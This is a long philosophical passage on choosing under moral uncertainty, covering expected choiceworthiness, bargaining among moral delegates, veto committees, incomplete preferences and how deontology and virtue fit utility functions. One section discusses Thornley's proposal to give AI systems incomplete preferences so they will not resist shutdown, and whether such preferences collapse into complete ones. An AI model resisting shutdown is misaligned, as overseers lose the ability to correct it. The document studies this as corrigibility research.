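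Lloyd also uses lottery tickets for choices between separate options. When a resource comes in several indivisible units, he holds a separate draw for each unit rather than one draw for all of them. With ten units and a credence of 0.6 in the first theory, that theory receives six units on average. The more finely the resource divides, the closer the result is likely to be to an exact 60–40 split, so the lottery's results approach those of his rule for divisible resources.

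The delegates can also put a price on moral knowledge. Lloyd imagines two equally credible theories, each of which scores a different purchase at 1,000 and a compromise purchase at 900. An infallible oracle offers to reveal the true theory for a fee. Each delegate is certain that their own theory is true, so each expects the oracle to confirm it and the whole budget to go to the purchase it recommends. Both will therefore pay any fee below 100. MEC gives the same figure without favouring either theory.

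Lloyd also considers an objection to any rule that ignores how units of choiceworthiness compare across theories. Suppose a person shifts her credence from a theory to an "amplified" version of it, on which every difference in choiceworthiness is a hundred times larger. This can change almost everything she does under MEC, but it changes nothing under the property-rights approach. Lloyd replies that there are no such comparisons between theories. When people say that killing animals is much worse if animals have rights, they mean that it is much worse relative to other wrongs, such as killing a human being, which is a comparison within a single theory.

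Lloyd applies this even to two utilitarian theories that differ only over whether animals count. MacAskill and colleagues think it obvious that saving a human life matters equally on both, but Lloyd says it might matter more on the theory that counts only humans. This raises the same problem as Sophie's dinner. If she doubts whether chickens can suffer, each delegate can average over the possibilities on their own theory's scale, but if she doubts whether chickens' suffering counts, her delegates have to bargain.

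## The case for a committee in which every member has a veto

A bargaining rule needs a fallback and a set of exponents to pick one of the many agreements that would benefit every delegate. A more cautious committee needs less, and changes what the person does only when no delegate objects. No single utility function describes such a committee, and its defenders consider this an advantage. A person with one utility function is a committee with one member, so the committee is the more general model.

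### Preference as agreement

The committee gives up the completeness axiom, so it can leave some pairs of gambles unranked without treating them as equally good. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates the difference with a woman who cares about love and money and is choosing a career. Life as an accountant scores 0 for love and 10 for money, and life as a musician scores 10 and 0. She is sure only that love's weight is between 40 and 60 per cent. The accountant's life wins by 6 to 4 at 40 per cent and loses by 4 to 6 at 60 per cent, so she has no preference. If the accountant's money score rises to 11, the totals for that life become 6.6 and 4.4, and she still has no preference because the musician's life still wins at 60 per cent. If she had been indifferent between the two lives, any increase in that score would have made her prefer the accountant's.

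Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out what remains of expected utility theory for people like her. They keep the other standard axioms and drop completeness. In place of one utility function there is then a set of them, U, and for any two lotteries A and B:

A is at least as good as B if and only if every function u in U gives A at least as high an expected value as B.

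One option is preferred to another when all the members of U agree on that ranking. Dubra and colleagues prove this multi-utility theorem for a compact space of prizes, which covers any finite list of outcomes.

The theorem has a geometric explanation when the list of outcomes is finite. Independence means that a shift of probability from one outcome to another is an improvement from every starting point or from none. Transitivity means that two improving shifts in a row make an improving shift, and half an improving shift is still an improvement. The improving shifts therefore form a cone, a wedge that widens from a point. Each utility function corresponds to a flat cut through the space of shifts, with the shifts that raise expected utility on one side. Completeness requires that every shift or its reverse lie in the cone, which is possible only if the cone fills one whole side of a single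 cut. Without completeness, the cone may be narrower, and then it takes several cuts to bound it.

The set U is unique "in a well-defined sense", and the qualification matters because some members can be redundant. For example, the manager with the weak colleague has utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based theories that score the false letter (10, 0, 0), the blunt letter (0, 10, 4) and the truthful letter (4, 7, 10). Each letter's virtue-based score equals 7.2 times its utilitarian score plus 7.6 times its deontological score, minus 72. Any change that the other two delegates both accept is therefore acceptable to the virtue-based delegate too. Removing that delegate would not change the manager's preferences over these letters or over lotteries between them.

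### Pizza by unanimous consent

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a committee of this kind that orders pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. They will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But they will not swap one topping for the other, because one member always vetoes the swap.

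Nobody can lead this committee through a circle of swaps to a loss, as the dean did with the academic. The committee accepts a swap only if it lowers no member's utility and raises at least one member's. The total of the members' utilities therefore rises with every swap, so a series of swaps can't bring the committee back to where it began. Charging a fee doesn't help the dean, because a member who minds paying will veto the swap. The committee therefore avoids the money pump for cyclic preferences even though it doesn't have complete preferences.

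A single function can describe the committee's choices among the four pizzas if it scores plain cheese 0, either topping 1 and both toppings 2, and the committee doesn't swap pizzas with equal scores. This fails when the shop adds a better pepperoni pizza that the pepperoni lover prefers to the ordinary one and the mushroom lover doesn't mind switching to from the ordinary one. The mushroom lover still won't give up mushrooms for it. Mushroom would then have to score the same as both pepperoni pizzas, even though the committee will trade the ordinary one for the better one.

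Wentworth also claims that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest such committee has as many members as the ordering's "order dimension", which is two for the pizzas and also two for the manager's letters if she leaves lotteries aside. Anyone who watched her refuse every swap could explain her refusals with two delegates who rank the letters in opposite orders, so they could never tell that she believes in three theories.

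Wentworth left uncertainty out and called its inclusion a wide-open problem, but part of the answer already existed. The multi-utility theorem covers gambles whose odds the agent knows, and Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, covers subjective probabilities. Nau shows that without completeness, a standard set of axioms yields a set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world. To get a committee whose members each have an ordinary probability function and an ordinary utility function, he has to strengthen one of the axioms. Moral delegates can share the person's beliefs about the facts, so the simpler multi-utility theorem provides most of what they need. Neither result covers preferences that depend on the agent's history, which were Wentworth's main interest.

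His leading example of such a history is a financial market. Traders accept only deals that suit them, so the market doesn't waste money, but what it will buy tomorrow depends on which traders got rich today. Prices alone don't reveal this, so he treats the distribution of wealth as a hidden part of the market's state. Traders never vote to give each other their wealth, so the market can't prefer one distribution to another. A person whose moral theories trade through delegates may have a similar hidden state. If her deontological delegate has already sold his share of her working hours, she will act differently next month from someone with identical credences whose delegate kept his.

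### The first draft wins

The manager's hidden state is the letter she has already drafted. If she has drafted the false letter, the utilitarian delegate vetoes any replacement. If she has drafted the blunt letter, the deontological delegate does the same. If she has had the talk and drafted the truthful letter, the utilitarian delegate prefers the false letter, but the other two delegates veto the change. Each letter is the best one according to some theory, so whichever she has drafted stays.

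Starting with no letter doesn't help much. No theory ranks sending nothing above any of the three letters, so the committee accepts the first one anybody suggests and then refuses to change it. With the same moral beliefs, the letter writer lies to the next employer if a colleague who likes flattery makes the first suggestion, and lists every fault if a stickler does.

This path dependence can cost her something on every theory. Suppose her deputy has left a draft in a drawer, and she thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that it is the false letter and a 65 per cent chance that it is the blunt one. Sending whatever is there amounts to the same lottery that every theory ranked below the talk when she thought of choosing at random. All three delegates would vote for the talk before she opens the drawer, and once she has opened it, one of them will veto the talk whichever letter she finds. (The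 delegates agree beforehand only if the chance of the false letter is between 30 and 40 per cent. Outside that range, either the utilitarian or the deontological delegate would rather take the chance.)

It therefore matters whether members vote on gambles or on their results. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) examine a conflict of this kind, known as opaque sweetening. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two envelopes holds the job as an accountant and which holds the job as a musician, and somebody then adds a dollar to the salary in the left envelope. Both envelopes give the woman the same chance of each job, but the left one pays a dollar more. However the coin lands, she has no preference between the job in the left envelope, even with the extra dollar, and the job in the right. Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must still prefer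 the left envelope. A committee whose members vote on expected scores would also choose it, because the dollar raises its expected score at every weight she might give to love. If the members voted after the envelopes were opened, one of them could veto a switch from the right envelope to the left.

Credence makes no difference to any of these vetoes. The manager's utilitarian delegate could block a change with a credence of 0.01 as easily as with 0.60. Under MEC, a theory she hardly believes might determine what she does if the stakes were enormous according to that theory. Its delegate on this committee couldn't determine what she does, but could block any change. Since nearly every change is bad according to some theory, a committee with one seat for each theory she can't rule out would rarely approve one.

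There is a better way to fill the seats. The manager could maximise expected choiceworthiness as far as she is able, and let the members stand for her doubts about the exchange rate. Suppose she thinks that a utilitarian point is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 points on the other two scales, and seats a member for each end of the range. With credences of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, they score the letters like this:

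| Option | Member at 0.8 | Member at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False glowing letter | 4.80 | 7.20 |
| Bluntly complete letter | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Talk, then a truthful letter | 5.17 | 6.13 |

Both members prefer either alternative to the blunt letter and disagree only about which alternative is better. If her credence in utilitarianism rose to 0.80 and the rest were split among the other theories in the same proportions as before, both members would favour the false letter. Her credences therefore affect the result again, and she is undecided only where the answer depends on an exchange rate she doesn't know. However, she must accept rough comparisons between theories, which a committee of the theories themselves never has to make.

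### A contract about anchovies

Four years after the first pizza, Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out an argument, which he credits to Nate Soares, that members with vetoes have a reason to sign some of them away. David and John must share a pizza, and their utilities are:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
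| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to exchange their pizza for another, and they accept an offer only if both prefer it. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each gave up his veto, they would end up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

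Whether that suits both of them depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose, for simplicity, that they will get just one offer. There is a 1/4 chance that they will hold mushroom and be offered anchovy, and a 3/4 chance that they will hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If both always waive their vetoes, David is more likely to lose an anchovy pizza than to gain one. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw, made as soon as the two men sign, that decides whether each gives up his veto. They set the odds so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same.

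| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Both waive their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| John waives his, David has a 1/3 chance of waiving | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.50 |

The last agreement only moves a quarter of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which makes each man better off by 0.25. Each gain is measured on that man's own scale, so the contract doesn't require comparing the two gains.

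The draw also fills in missing preferences. If David loses his veto, the pair ranks sausage above pepperoni, pepperoni above anchovy, anchovy above mushroom, and mushroom above cheese. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked, but giving them equal scores no longer causes a contradiction, because no third pizza is unranked against both. In either case, one utility function fits the pair's choices. Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever the members rank B above A and can't rank C against either, some contract makes all of them better off in expectation. They also argue that once the members have signed every such contract, the committee behaves like a single utility maximiser, at least over definite outcomes.

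The contract doesn't determine which utility maximiser the committee becomes. Once John gives up his veto, both men gain if the probability that David waives his is anywhere between 1/6 and 2/3, so they have to bargain over the exact probability. If the talks fail, everyone keeps his veto, so the committee at least has a ready fallback, whereas bargaining theorists had to invent one for imaginary delegates.

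Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their own argument. If David and John disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no odds that both accept, although they could bet against each other instead. A pizza may also be worth more for what it can be traded for later than for its taste, and that value changes as time runs out. Wentworth and Lorell also find their assumption about foresight odd, because the members consider each swap without thinking about the next one, yet sign a contract entirely for the sake of later swaps. Moral delegates who share one person's beliefs wouldn't disagree about which offers are likely, but the problem with foresight remains, and the replies concentrate on it.

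### Planning ahead with the gaps left open

Thornley had a practical reason to resist the conclusion. He had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down, and the proposal fails if such preferences tend to become complete. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he had already reviewed the theorems cited for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or else act against its own interests, and found that none of them proves it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for instance, doesn't show that an agent who violates the completeness axiom will be worse off for it.

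His reply to the anchovy contract is the Caprice Rule, which he names after Brian Weatherson's rule for people with several probability functions. Under this rule, the agent compares whole sequences of trades. She must not follow a sequence if another available one ends at least as well on each of her utility functions and better on at least one. She may choose any of the remaining sequences.

A small decision tree shows the difference. David and John have a mushroom pizza. They can keep it or swap it for anchovy. If they swap, they can then stop or swap again for pepperoni.

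| Plan | David | John | Under vetoes at each step | Under the Caprice Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the mushroom pizza | 1 | 2 | The pair ends here | Forbidden |
| Swap for anchovy and stop | 3 | 1 | John blocks it | Allowed |
| Swap for anchovy, then for pepperoni | 2 | 3 | John blocks it | Allowed |

John's veto at the first step leaves them both with a worse pizza than they could have had. Under the Caprice Rule, they see that they can get pepperoni, so they rule out mushroom at the start. A contract would then gain them nothing in this tree, and they still don't rank anchovy against pepperoni.

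The rule also requires the pair to remember which options they have passed up. Suppose they begin with pepperoni, can swap it for anchovy, and can then swap the anchovy for mushroom. Each swap is between unranked pizzas, so if they forgot their earlier options, they might make both swaps and end up with a pizza they both like less than pepperoni. Under the Caprice Rule, they may swap pepperoni for anchovy, but they may not then swap anchovy for mushroom, because they have already passed up pepperoni.

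Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answers that agents can include this uncertainty in their plans. Suppose that after David and John swap mushroom for anchovy, they are offered pepperoni with probability q. If they plan to accept it, David expects 3 − q and John expects 1 + 2q, compared with 1 and 2 if they keep the mushroom pizza. When q is at least one half, the plan is better for David and no worse for John, so the rule forbids them to keep the mushroom pizza. When q is 0.4, John expects only 1.8 from the plan, so the rule allows them to keep it.

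Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this kind of reply into theorems. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans acceptable to her now and picks any that none of the others strictly beat at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent who follows this rule, working backwards from the end of the decision tree, never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain by her own preferences, even when she is uncertain what will happen. She uses the earlier comparisons only as a tie-breaker, so she never has to choose against a preference, as the academic with cyclic preferences would have to if she stuck to a plan.

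The manager can use the same idea on her deputy's draft. Before she opens the drawer, she rules out the plan of sending whatever she finds, because the talk is better on every theory. If she then finds the false letter and has the talk anyway, the utilitarian delegate objects, but she as a whole never preferred the false letter to the talk. She should still be careful about the freedom to choose as she likes. Faced with three letters and no draft, she might pick between the false and the blunt one with a coin weighted 35 to 65. That lottery is worse than the talk on all three theories, even though neither letter is. She therefore has to count random ways of choosing as plans and apply the rule to them too.

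### Whether the gaps close anyway

Wentworth objected that Petersen's theorems only move the problem to the beginning. The agent picks a plan at the start, and from then on it behaves just as an agent with complete preferences would. If a machine is supposed to allow its own shutdown, Wentworth cares how it behaves, not whether other plans would also have been acceptable.

Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. The same goes for the woman choosing a career. Given a choice of the accountant's job, the same job with a raise, and the musician's job, she may choose music the first time and the accountant's job with the raise the second. If she had preferred music all along, she would have chosen it both times.

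Someone who watches a person live one life sees only one plan carried out, and can always fit a utility function to it afterwards. This would not be possible if the observer could also see what she would do if she faced the same choices again. The claim that a single utility function describes a person is about her choices across many situations, and by that standard the committee that plans ahead still doesn't have one.

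Surprises can permanently close some gaps. Suppose David and John chose anchovy over pepperoni on a whim, and then get an unexpected offer of mushroom. They have no ranking between anchovy and mushroom, but they must refuse, because mushroom is worse than the pepperoni they turned down. To an observer, they now seem to prefer anchovy to mushroom. Petersen shows that there is a limit to this effect. If comparability is transitive, the options fall into classes, and the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many surprises she meets, she can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. Here mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy another, and David and John can still choose either pepperoni or anchovy. Petersen has proved this only for decision trees without chance events.

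I think Thornley and Petersen make the stronger case in arguing that incomplete preferences need not lead to a loss. But moral advice should do more than avoid loss. All three of the manager's letters would do that, and she came to the committee to find out which one to write. She would get more guidance from a contract between her delegates, but they would have to bargain to reach one.

### Coalitions that agree on a procedure

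The contracts in the anchovy example push a committee towards one utility function. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that a group should want this. In *Coalitional agency*, he suggests that an agent may deliberately protect the goals it has instead of letting them converge on a single one. His 2025 example about cake shows that a weighted sum of utilities doesn't protect each member's interests separately after a merger. Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much of it they get, and they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. If the weights favour Alice, she gets all the cake, and if they favour Bob, he does. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets what, and the smallest bribe will move all the cake from one to the other.

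One reply is that equal weights can be a good deal for both of them before they know whose cakes will be cheaper. Suppose their money will buy ten cakes for one of them or eight for the other, and a coin toss decides which of them is cheaper to supply. If they split the money evenly, each gets five cakes or four, an average of 4.5. If the merged agent spends everything on the cheaper one, each gets ten cakes or none, an average of five. Ngo accepts the arithmetic but answers that the deal is fragile, because each of them gains by lying about costs and whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to leave.

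Ngo therefore wants coalitions to bargain over methods of decision instead of outcomes, and to choose methods under which honesty is each member's best strategy. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut and the other choose. A coalition could also give each member sole charge of one kind of decision, or let the members vote. For disputes about values, he favours picking a ballot by lottery, as Newberry and Ord do in their parliament, although he notes that members who expect to bargain would have a reason to start with extreme positions. He acknowledges that the scheme is still a sketch. In a description of the research he supervises, he also complains that existing theories don't describe well how agents merge with or threaten one another.

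Lying is less of a worry inside one person's head, because she can stipulate that her imagined delegates report their scores truthfully and keep their word. Ngo's other reason for bargaining over methods applies to her in full. A contract that covered every situation she might face would be far too long to write, and her delegates can't trade away a veto over a case that none of them has thought of. A standing rule, such as giving the deontological delegate the last word on promises and the utilitarian the last word on donations, would cover such cases in advance. It would also limit each delegate's veto to the matters its theory covers best, so a draft would no longer win merely because it was already on her desk.

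## Whether duties and virtues can be given utility functions

The manager can give the deontological delegate the last word on promises while knowing only which option that delegate would choose. MEC and Nash bargaining, however, use each theory's scores for gambles, so every delegate must have a utility function. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede in a footnote that some moral theories have none. A theory may, for instance, rank options in a circle or judge every gamble by its worst outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't know how to adapt bargaining to such theories, and they think MEC has the same difficulty.

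Utilitarianism is easy to express as a utility function. Utilitarians already assign each outcome a number, the total welfare in it, and they usually rank gambles by the expected total. Deontologists start from what a person may or may not do, and virtue ethicists from what sort of person to be, so someone has to translate their theories into utility functions.

### Writing duties into outcomes

Philosophers usually translate a theory that isn't about consequences by "consequentialising" it, which means looking for a ranking of outcomes that reproduces its verdicts, so that an act is permissible exactly when no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. James Dreier described the basic method in 1993, in a passage that Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*. The method is to count whatever the theory treats as relevant about an act among the act's consequences. An act's outcome then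 includes the act itself, so if people ought not to break promises, a broken promise is a bad consequence.

Even if broken promises count as bad, maximising utility can require breaking one, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* shows. Abe can break a promise to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one, so if everybody ranked outcomes the same way, Abe ought to break his, which common sense forbids. Consequentialisers such as Amartya Sen and Douglas Portmore therefore let the ranking depend on the agent. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank breaking his own as worse than Bert and Carl breaking theirs, even though a bystander has no reason to.

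The ranking must also depend on time. Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that deontologists typically forbid a lie now even when it is the only way to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later. With both adjustments, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* formulates an absolute ban on lying as roughly the requirement that each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

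Rankings that depend on the agent cause no trouble within one person, because all her delegates rank her own acts, but rankings that depend on time can. Suppose that on Monday she can arrange to tell either one lie on Tuesday or five on Wednesday. Neither plan involves lying on Monday, so the deontological delegate may well prefer the single lie. On Tuesday, that plan would require her to lie that day, so he would now prefer the five lies on Wednesday. He ranks the plans differently on different days, so he has no single ranking for the week, and by Tuesday he would want to break a contract he signed on Monday.

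Portmore describes a mechanical way to consequentialise a theory, the Footian Procedure. One ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives. If the theory also treats some acts as morally better than others, one copies those differences into the ranking. Critics call the result a gimmick, and W. D. Ross argued that a broken promise is bad only because breaking it is wrong, which would mean the ranking gets the explanation backwards. Neither complaint matters much to someone who just wants a delegate with the right preferences. Seth Lazar consequentialises his own deontological theory only so that he can apply decision theory to it when information is imperfect.

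A more serious gap is that verdicts about outcomes that are sure to happen don't settle verdicts about gambles. The deontological 7 for the manager's truthful letter stands for a gamble between the other two letters, and nobody can derive that number from a list of what duty requires and forbids. The manager would need a deontological theory of risk, and according to *Duty and Doubt*, deontologists have not offered a systematic one.

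### Permissions and acts beyond duty

Brown argues that some theories resist consequentialising altogether, even on a definition that favours the consequentialiser. He takes consequentialism to be the claim that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that an option is right if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. He proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

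- Agent neutrality: which of a given set of outcomes it is right to choose does not depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: in every situation, at least one option is right.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another wrong in some situation, the second is never right where the first is available.

Abe's duty violates agent neutrality. Brown thinks that agent-relative rankings give each person a separate thing to maximise, so there is no such thing as "the good". Howard disagrees, arguing in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that agent-neutral value is consistent with duties like Abe's. This dispute hardly affects a delegate who represents a theory inside one person, but the other two conditions do affect such a delegate.

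If a theory contains absolute rights that can conflict, a person may face a choice in which every option is wrong. Dreier regards such theories as implausible. Martin Peterson suggests representing the dilemma as a cyclic ranking, in which each option is worse than some other, but no utility function can represent such a ranking.

Dominance fails for theories that allow some leeway. Brown's example is a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the maximum welfare available. An option worth 80 is wrong when the alternatives are worth 100 and 120, because the minimum is then 96, but right when they are worth 100 and 60, because the minimum is then 80. No single ranking can reproduce both verdicts, since the first requires the option worth 100 to rank above the one worth 80 and the second requires them to rank equally.

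Supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty, cause similar trouble. Suppose you have one aspirin left, and you can take it for your own severe headache or give it to a stranger with a mild one. Both seem permissible, and giving it away is generous. If your deontological delegate scores the gift higher, he will bargain for it as he would for a duty. If he scores the two equally, he will give up nothing for the sake of generosity, and a slight improvement in either option will make that option obligatory.

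Ted Sider's solution ranks outcomes in two ways, by how good they are overall and by how good they are for everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Taking the aspirin is best overall and giving it away is best for others, so you may do either. But the rule doesn't permit you to favour yourself when others would gain more. Suppose you and two strangers are in equal, moderate pain, and you have two opioid tablets. You need both because you have built up a tolerance, while each stranger needs only one. Giving the tablets away is better overall and better for others, so Sider's rule would require it.

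Portmore discusses a variant, Schefflerian utilitarianism, in which the agent's own welfare counts ten times as much as anyone else's in the first ranking. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, keeping the tablets scores 10 on that ranking and giving them away scores 2. On the ranking for others, the scores are 0 and 2. You may again do either. The factor of ten is arbitrary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. As with the committee with vetoes, an option is ruled out only when the same alternative beats it on both rankings. A theory that leaves people some latitude may therefore need its own committee to represent it, and neither MEC nor Nash bargaining allows for a delegate with two sets of scores.

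### A duty that no amount of welfare outweighs

In Dreier's recipe, an absolute prohibition gets "lexically prior" weight, a term that comes from the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A ranking with an absolute prohibition on killing compares outcomes first by how many people the agent kills, with fewer always better, and uses total welfare only to break ties. It compares gambles the same way, using the expected number of killings and then expected welfare. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but it violates continuity.

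For the outcomes (0, 10), (0, 0) and (1, 0), listed from best to worst, continuity requires some gamble between the best and the worst to be exactly as good as (0, 0). No such gamble exists. Any chance of (1, 0) raises the expected number of killings above zero, which makes the gamble worse than (0, 0), and without that chance the gamble is just (0, 10), which is better. If a utility function assigned 1 to the best outcome, 0 to the worst and some number below 1 to (0, 0), a gamble whose chance of the best outcome lay between that number and 1 would score higher than (0, 0), though the theory ranks it lower.

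In practice, welfare would almost never count, since two acts rarely carry exactly the same risk of killing someone. A delegate with this ranking would close an ambulance service to lower the chance of running over a pedestrian by one in a billion. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) examines the proposal that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, which would let absolutists give usable advice. But ignored risks can add up to a large one. Suppose a driver ignores any risk below 10 in 100,000, and each of her trips has a 9 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. If she makes one trip a day for 55 years, she has about an 84 per cent chance of killing at least one person.

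Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele used infinite utilities to represent duties in *Modelling the Moral Dimension of Decisions* (2010). In their model, as Tarsney reports it, an absolutely forbidden act has a utility of minus infinity, an absolutely required one has plus infinity, and everything else is finite. Expected values then become uninformative. An act with a tiny chance of violating a duty has an expected value of minus infinity, the same as an act that certainly violates it. An act that might fulfil a duty and might violate one has no defined expected value, and plausibly every act is of this kind. Tarsney calls the result "Pascalian paralysis". Under MEC, anyone with a positive credence in such a theory would be paralysed too, because any positive credence multiplied by infinity is still infinite.

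A lexical delegate could take part in a parliament, because delegates only have to compare lotteries, but he would negotiate very badly. He would give up all his votes on every question of welfare in exchange for a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of killing, and the other delegates would gladly make so small a concession. So a prohibition that would determine every decision under MEC could have almost no influence in a parliament except over killing.

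The obvious repair is to give killing a large but finite weight, so that one killing counts as much as W deaths that the agent merely fails to prevent. An act that certainly saves n lives but has a probability r of killing someone is then worth n − rW, so the lives saved outweigh the risk when r is below n/W. If W is 1,000, the agent may accept any risk below 1 in 1,000 to save one life, and any risk below 1 in 100 to save ten. She may also kill an innocent person to save 1,001 others.

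The weight of a killing relative to a life saved, W, has to be the same for small risks and for catastrophes. Suppose an ambulance trip has a 1 in 100 chance of saving a life and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian. The driver should go only if W is below 10,000, but then she should also kill one person to save 10,000. A higher W would rule out that killing, but it would also rule out the trip. Tarsney thinks that treating duties as finite weights in an expected value gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology.

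The weight also affects the other delegates under MEC. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot that can save one person it sees in the right-hand room or break into the left-hand room, which has a 50 per cent chance of containing four people. Under utilitarianism, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. Under deontology, which includes a duty to save a person in plain danger, they score −10,000 and −1,000. The robot has a credence of only 0.01 in deontology, yet it chooses the right room, because the expected choiceworthiness is −11.98 there and −100.99 in the left room. With these scores, it would choose the right room at any credence in deontology above 1 in 9,001. Under Nash bargaining with the worst scores as the fallback, the robot would choose the left room with a probability of 99 per cent, because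 the size of a theory's numbers would make no difference.

### When a duty may or may not apply

An absolutist who rejects weights can instead forbid any act whose probability of violating a duty exceeds a threshold. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith criticised this approach in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, which Tarsney retells, two skiers are each about to trigger a separate avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him. Your moral theory requires you to kill a deliberate attacker in defence of others and absolutely forbids killing an innocent person, but you don't know whether either skier realises what he is doing.

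Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and each skier has an independent 9 per cent chance of being innocent. You ought to shoot the first skier, and you ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 per cent, so you ought not to shoot both. The threshold also looks arbitrary, since nothing seems to explain why it should be 10 per cent rather than 11.

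Tarsney answers the charge of arbitrariness with stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. He imagines having tickets to a big game and a vague memory of promising to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If he did promise, painting is better than anything else could be, and the game is worse. With a 50 per cent chance that he promised, the options compare like this:

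| Chance of a result at least as good as | Painting | The game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |
| Painting without having promised | 100% | 50% |
| The game without having promised | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting is never behind and is sometimes ahead, so he should paint. At 49 per cent, the game has a 51 per cent chance of reaching the third level and painting only 49 per cent, so neither option dominates. The threshold of one half therefore follows from the argument and is not assumed. Only the order of the results matters, so a lexical ranking is enough. Some Catholic theologians reached a similar rule for morally risky acts, known as probabiliorism. The threshold can also be lower than one half. If there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and he will enjoy himself less than he would painting, he must paint once the probability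 of a promise reaches 40 per cent.

The rule treats all duties alike, which is hard to accept. A judge should surely worry about punishing a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that stochastic dominance sets only a minimum requirement, and that deontologists may add stricter principles. He grants, though, that it will be hard to make the threshold depend on how serious the duty is without reintroducing weights. Lazar's *In dubious battle* compares a threshold like the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" with fitting deontology into decision theory, and finds the threshold unworkable.

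Tarsney argues that deontologists judge each choice by itself. In the skier case, each shot is permissible, so shooting both skiers is too, even with one bullet, because you are still making two choices. But if you can only hit both or neither, you make just one choice, and its 17 per cent risk is over the threshold. You may therefore kill both with a single bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

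His reply makes it hard for a delegate to negotiate. A delegate who relies on stochastic dominance alone can't rank painting against the game when the chance of a promise is 49 per cent, so he can't supply the scores that MEC and Nash bargaining use, although he could sit on a committee with vetoes. And if deontological theories assign no value to packages of separate choices, as Tarsney suggests, the delegate can't tell whether a concession today is worth a better result next month.

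### What a virtuous delegate would rank

John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can codify virtue. However carefully a person wrote down rules for living well, applying them mechanically would strike her as wrong in some cases. On his view, a virtuous person sees what a situation calls for without relying on a formula. Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), defines a right act as what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. She allows for rules such as "do what is honest", but applying them takes judgement that a novice lacks.

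Virtue may still have a utility function. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires only that an agent's preferences fit a certain pattern, and a virtuous person's preferences may fit it even if nobody can state a rule that generates them. If they do, one could ask a perfectly virtuous person to choose between pairs of gambles and build the function from her choices. But the manager isn't that person and can't consult her. Uncodifiability is therefore a stronger objection to using the function for guidance than to the claim that it exists.

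There are better reasons to doubt that virtue has a utility function. Hursthouse thinks that two virtuous people may face the same dilemma, choose differently and both act well, which suggests that their shared ideal leaves some options unranked. McDowell held that for a virtuous person the attractions of a wrong act are silenced, so that they give her no reason to do it. If that holds for the false letter, no increase in what the colleague gains from it could improve its score. The ranking would then be close to lexical and have the same difficulty with continuity.

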